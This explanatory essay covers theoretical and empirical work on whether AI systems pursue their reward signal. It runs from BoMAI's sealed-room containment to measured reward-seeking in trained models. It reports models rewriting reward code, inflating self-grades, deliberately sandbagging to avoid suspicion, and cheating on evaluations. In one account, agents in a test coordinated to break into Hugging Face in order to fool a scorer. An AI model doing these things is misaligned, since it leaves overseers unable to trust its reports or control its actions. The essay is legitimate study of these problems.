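*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, describes an agent that still seeks reward, but whose design is meant to make power over the outside world useless for getting it. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward. BoMAI considers only the rewards of the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

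BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received every reward it was trying to maximise. A causal influence diagram of the design has no path from BoMAI's actions, through the outside world, to the rewards of the same episode.

To help BoMAI learn how its environment works, a human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes. These episodes become rarer as the agent has less to learn from them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but present this as speculation.

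Tampering is still possible in a sealed room, because the computer stores the rewards in memory. BoMAI might suppose that its reward is the number in a memory cell, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the intended one, just as the proximal model does in Cohen's magic-box example.

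The design therefore penalises hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the hypothesis uses for this and β is between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes is not penalised. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current rewards needs extra cells to track the outside world during the episode, while one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens does not. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of ten billion.

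The safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1. A hypothesis is harmless here if BoMAI can't raise its current rewards through the outside world. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs it.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't harmless needs more memory during an episode than the truth does.

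The last assumption is the least certain. To support it, the paper compares programs that did well on ten simple control tasks and finds that larger environments tended to need larger neural networks. This is weak evidence that modeling a whole world takes more memory than modeling a room, and the paper calls it preliminary.

The room would also be expensive. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. The paper estimates that a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

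No computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't give a date by which BoMAI will be safe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans involving it.

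Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to seek unearned reward, because an answer that convinces the operator gets as much reward as a correct one. The paper suggests that if an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team could ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its next proposal. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward, but the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing outside that BoMAI could have influenced. BoMAI also has an incentive to persuade the operator to stay, because it loses the rest of its rewards if the door opens early.

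### Yampolskiy's verdict

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed remedies and concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for rational, self-improving systems above a certain level of capability. He described the consensus view as being that an agent will reject changes that are bad by its present goals. He objected that the agent has to predict the effects of each change correctly. If it is right 99% of the time and makes trillions of decisions a second, he argued, it will go astray as soon as someone turns it on.

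His calculation treats every decision as a decision about self-modification, which is far too pessimistic. But an agent that judged only ten changes with 99% accuracy would still have about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake, and with a thousand changes a mistake would be nearly certain. The later work on reward tampering establishes only what an agent has a reason to do, so it doesn't rule out an agent damaging its reward function by mistake.

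He also worried that an agent which fully understood its own design might conclude that its real aim is to fulfil goals in general, and switch to an easier one. The later work deals better with this worry. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function would give that switch a low score, unless the easier goal also served the current one. Designers can now write down that scoring rule and the conditions it depends on, and check a proposed system against them.

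Yampolskiy also doubted that designers could protect a reward function by hiding it or building it into hardware, since a superintelligent system would probably break the protection or get someone else to do it. This objection applies less to BoMAI's room, because the agent has nothing to gain outside it during an episode, as long as the room stays sealed. If a message could get out and change the operator's behaviour before the episode ended, BoMAI could again gain from influencing the outside world.

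None of these papers describes a capable agent that someone could build. BoMAI needs far too much computation to run, and the 2017 paper describes its quantiliser as extremely inefficient. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that an important next step was still to turn their design principles into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

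## Do trained AI systems pursue their reward signal?

AIXI maximises reward because it is defined by a formula for doing so. Developers don't write such a formula into a language model. They train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and use reward to decide how to adjust them. Whether the trained network pursues reward depends on what the training produces, not on how reinforcement learning is defined.

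Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it mostly won't. His essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights θ after each action roughly like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and the last term is the direction of change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The reward *r* determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite one if *r* is below the usual reward *b*. The constant α sets the overall step size. In AIXI's formula, the agent compares rewards to choose between actions, whereas here the reward comes after the choice and changes the network's weights. The network need not receive *r* as an input or predict it.

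Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever went on in the robot's network beforehand, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. AIXI would try to control the button once it learned what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why this robot would. Nothing has ever reinforced thoughts about the button, and pressing it would only strengthen the robot's tendency to press it again.

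The two kinds of agent also differ in what they have to try first. Aslanides's small version of AIXI walked straight to the blue tile because its model predicted the reward there. A policy-gradient learner has to reach the tile by chance before it can learn to go there. If a robot has a one in a million chance per episode of pressing its own button, there is only about a 1% chance that it will do so in 10,000 episodes, and until it does, no update can directly reinforce pressing. Some learning algorithms are proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

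He grants that an agent might press the button by accident early in training and learn to want to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. By then the agent should care about tidiness, and it can predict that a version of itself addicted to the button would stop tidying. Hibbard's agent refuses to rewrite its utility function by the same reasoning.

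Turner accepts the argument about AIXI itself, agreeing that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. But he denies that real systems trained with reinforcement learning turn into AIXI as they improve.

His objection also doesn't remove all of the danger. A footnote in the essay quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to it, as saying that the AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. An agent that cares only about tidy rooms could therefore fight people for control of the reward channel even if it didn't want reward.

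### Does training select for reward seekers?

One argument that trained systems will pursue reward is that training keeps whatever gets high reward, and a system that aims at reward should get the most. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that want the goal, agents that want red things and agents that want reward.

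That holds only while the three coincide. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 coding tasks with an automated grader. In 95 of them, the grader rewards what the user wants. In the other 5, a flaw makes it reward something else. A model that always does what the user wants gets full marks on 95 tasks, while one that works out what the grader checks for gets full marks on all 100, so training favours the second model. Training would equally favour a model that had memorised five separate tricks, but as the tasks become more varied, the list of tricks grows, and a general habit of working out what the grader checks for can replace it.

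In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect more reward-seeking as developers scale up reinforcement learning. They add that the usual remedy for a bad proxy, training on cases where the proxy and the real objective favour different behaviour, may not work here. If developers correct the grader in those cases, a model that accurately predicts what the grader will reward will also do well in them, so training won't penalise its reward-seeking.

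Language models also weaken another of Turner's arguments. He asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A robot that starts with random weights probably wouldn't. But a language model has read a large part of the internet before reinforcement learning begins, including much about graders, test suites and reward, so it can already have thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse this case. He also allowed that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward, since they would be useful for tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

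### Agents that plan

The objection is weakest against agents that choose by searching through possible plans. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes considers such an agent, which he thinks would resemble a brain. It has a model that predicts the results of its plans and a learned value function that estimates how good each predicted result is. Rewards train the value function, whose estimates determine which plan the agent chooses.

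If programmers connect the reward function to a button on the wall, Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting someone to press it, much as a person wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. This assumes that the agent already understands the world fairly well, can see the button being pressed, and has no other source of reward strong enough to compete. The agent also has to experience a few presses, because being told about the button isn't enough, but it doesn't need millions. Similarly, a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to get back there and book a table.

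Such an agent could be very useful for a while. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account, after a year of checking for crimes and other "funny business". The arrangement works until the agent can manipulate him or take the button. He calls this a terrible plan because the agent will then probably want to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

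This argument is close to the one about AIXI, but AIXI values the number on its input channel, while Byrnes's agent values an event in the world, the pressing of the button. It values that event because it reliably came just before the reward. Byrnes can't say exactly what the agent would do with unlimited power. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it or make more buttons, depending on how its value function generalises to new situations. Once it tries one of these, the resulting reward updates its value function, so over time its values should move closer to whatever produces reward.

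One commenter doubted that the craving would survive, since many addicts want to stop wanting the drug, and a clever agent might likewise treat its attachment to the button as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because they have other desires that the drug interferes with, and his recipe switches those off first. That answers the commenter, but it means the result may not apply to an agent that went through ordinary training with many sources of reward. Such an agent would have other desires and might side with them against the button, as Turner expects.

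### Exploits, tampering and motives

People use "reward hacking" for at least three things, and the argument about AIXI needs the rarest of them.

A system exploits a flawed reward function when it gets a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, while the scoring works as they built it. For example, a coding model might write a program that does nothing but return the expected test answers. A system tampers with the reward if it changes the scoring code, its inputs or the recorded score. A system has reward as a goal if it chooses actions based on what it thinks will be rewarded.

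Exploiting and tampering are behaviours, and neither proves that a system has reward as its goal. A network might return the expected answers because similar programs did well in training, without representing a grader. It might edit a scoring script because it mistook the script for a bug. A system can also pursue reward for years by doing excellent work, if that is what gets rewarded.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What that evidence leaves open |
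|---|---|---|
| The system exploited a flaw | A high score for work that doesn't do the task, from scoring code that ran as written | Whether the system had any idea of a grader |
| The system tampered | A change to the scoring code, its inputs or its records | Whether it wanted the reward or something else |
| The system has reward as a goal | Its behaviour changes when its beliefs about what earns reward change | Whether it wants reward for its own sake |

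Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Højmark and colleagues consider this reasoning unreliable evidence of a model's motives, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does.

Even the test in the last row can't distinguish a system that values reward for its own sake from one that wants to score well for some further reason, such as keeping its developers from retraining it. The two should behave differently when a grader loses its power over the system, since the second kind would then have no reason to please the grader.

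Turner set a stricter test than the one in the last row of the table. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A system can pass the table's test by taking the grader's wishes into account, yet fail Turner's because it cares more about the task.

### A model that marks its own work

In an early experiment on tampering by language models, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models rewrote that code without being trained to. They did this in fewer than 1% of trials, but neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks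 nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior completely.

This result offers evidence for both sides. It shows that a habit of exploiting flaws can spread to tampering, but the models nearly always left the code alone, even though they had every opportunity to tamper and their training had encouraged it. AIXI would not behave this way. According to the review, the curriculum was artificial, and the same thing might not happen under natural conditions.

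Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering much easier. They had a model do a task and then grade its own answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward, which in effect gave the model a delusion box that always worked, because it could get full reward for any answer by writing a 1.

They first prove that the best policy in this position is always to fake the grade, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Ring and Orseau had made a similar argument about a reward-seeking agent that is certain its delusion box works. The proof doesn't show that training will find that policy.

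The experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review is positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods Turner wrote about. The most important comparison is between two conditions in which the model graded itself using the same prompt.

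| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Average grade minus true score, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | – |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's grade for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, the true score was about 0.20. The models greatly overrated their summaries even when nothing depended on the grade, so linking the grade to the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. On film reviews, inflation with the link was only about 0.20. Without the link, the models hardly inflated their grades on film reviews or arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

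These results confirm that when a model controls its reward channel, the reward stops measuring the quality of its work. They are much weaker evidence about the model's motives. REINFORCE makes any output more likely if an above-average reward follows it, and the setup guaranteed that a higher grade led to a higher reward. A network could therefore learn to write high grades without any notion of reward, just as Turner's robot learned to pick up rubbish.

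The link also removed every incentive to do the task, since a good summary earned no more reward than a bad one with the same grade. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflation as sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned Mistral no extra reward, so it could have just kept an ability that the training didn't disturb.

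Africa and Ting warn that larger models might behave differently. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when the grades didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model has reward as a goal, researchers need to change only its beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, do this by writing thousands of fake documents that describe what the grader likes, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, and training the model further on them. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so the model can't just copy what it reads.

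One belief at a time turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use *f*:

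$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: } f,\ \text{users: not } f) \;-\; R(\text{grader: not } f,\ \text{users: } f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows the users. A model that ignores both gets a gap of about zero. (For the coding styles, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds so that a style that is already very common or very rare doesn't hide the effect.) They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

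They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so training had made them more sensitive to the grader in particular.

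In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty in one version of the documents, while in the other the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Snapshot | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
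|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot looks dishonest in one column and very honest in the other, and the columns differ only in what it had read about who wanted what. Someone who tested it only in the second situation would have had good reason to trust it. Yudkowsky described this problem with trusting a clean record for reward-driven agents, and it has now been measured in a trained network.

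The researchers made the same kind of comparison with gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run, and a version others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Learning to exploit flaws therefore seems to make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in general, including when it can't cheat.

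Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same behaviour in other models. In one hand-picked example, a user asks an o3 snapshot for an odd number, but a note attached to the request reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model answers with an even number. The two snapshots wrote about graders in roughly 30% of the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Anthropic has reported a model that obtained the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

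This is evidence against the strong form of Turner's objection. Reinforcement learning did make these networks give more weight to what earns reward, and this determined what the late snapshot did in the promise test. But this doesn't show that the networks have become small versions of AIXI. The late snapshot broke its promise in order to finish a task, and no option in that test offered reward without work. A network can put satisfying the grader ahead of satisfying anyone else without pursuing the score itself.

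The results also come from model snapshots that no customer used, tested on a narrow range of tasks. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as specific to particular contexts, so a model might take graders into account when coding but not when chatting. Some models also recognized the test. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was scored as loyal to users even though it was trying to satisfy the grader.

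### Cheating in the 2026 evaluations

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, could not reliably estimate the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

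| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model learned about tests that were supposed to be hidden, and in another it extracted the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

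The figures show how much of a model's apparent success can come from exploiting flaws, but not why the model exploits them. METR thinks that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may have affected how often the model cheated. That would be expected if cheating is a habit that certain phrases set off, but also if the model reads the instructions for clues about what will score.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It would be more worried by a later model that cheated much less, because that model might have learned to hide its cheating. METR submitted its post to OpenAI for approval before publishing it, but says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

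A month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers.

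The agents' reasoning supports this. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had got the answer improperly. They worked hard on ways to alter that record, and wherever METR saw them explain why, they were trying to fool the scorer and not a person. They were trying to interfere with the measurement itself, which goes beyond exploiting a flaw.

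The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check they feared, and the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out. So they were acting on a belief about what would score, which is what Højmark and colleagues look for in a reward seeker. But nobody ran the same agents with the opposite belief to see whether they would have left Hugging Face alone.

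Other details don't fit a pure reward seeker well. Some agents risked failing their own task in experiments that could only help the others, and many joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help other agents. AIXI would never give up its own reward for another agent's. The sacrifice may have been small, since the agents that organised these experiments looked for volunteers with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. An OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents. The experiments also took place during a test, where scores would not normally change the agents' weights. If the agents cared about the score anyway, they had carried that concern over from training into a setting that offered no training reward.

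METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, which is what Turner's objection is about. It had six days on site to review over a thousand very long records, and left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and may have made its motives look better than they were.

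Agents may start cheating because a task is going badly rather than because they want a high score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions demand, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories that contained no cheating to extract a pattern of internal network activity that represents a task going badly. In three models, the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, and on very hard or impossible coding tasks it rose in the steps before the model cheated.

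Weakening the pattern moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further made the model misread failed tests as passes. If most cheating starts this way, developers could prevent some of it by not setting impossible tasks, whether or not the model pursues reward. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the pattern didn't distinguish runs where the model cheated from runs where it failed honestly, so something else must determine whether that model cheats once a task is going badly.
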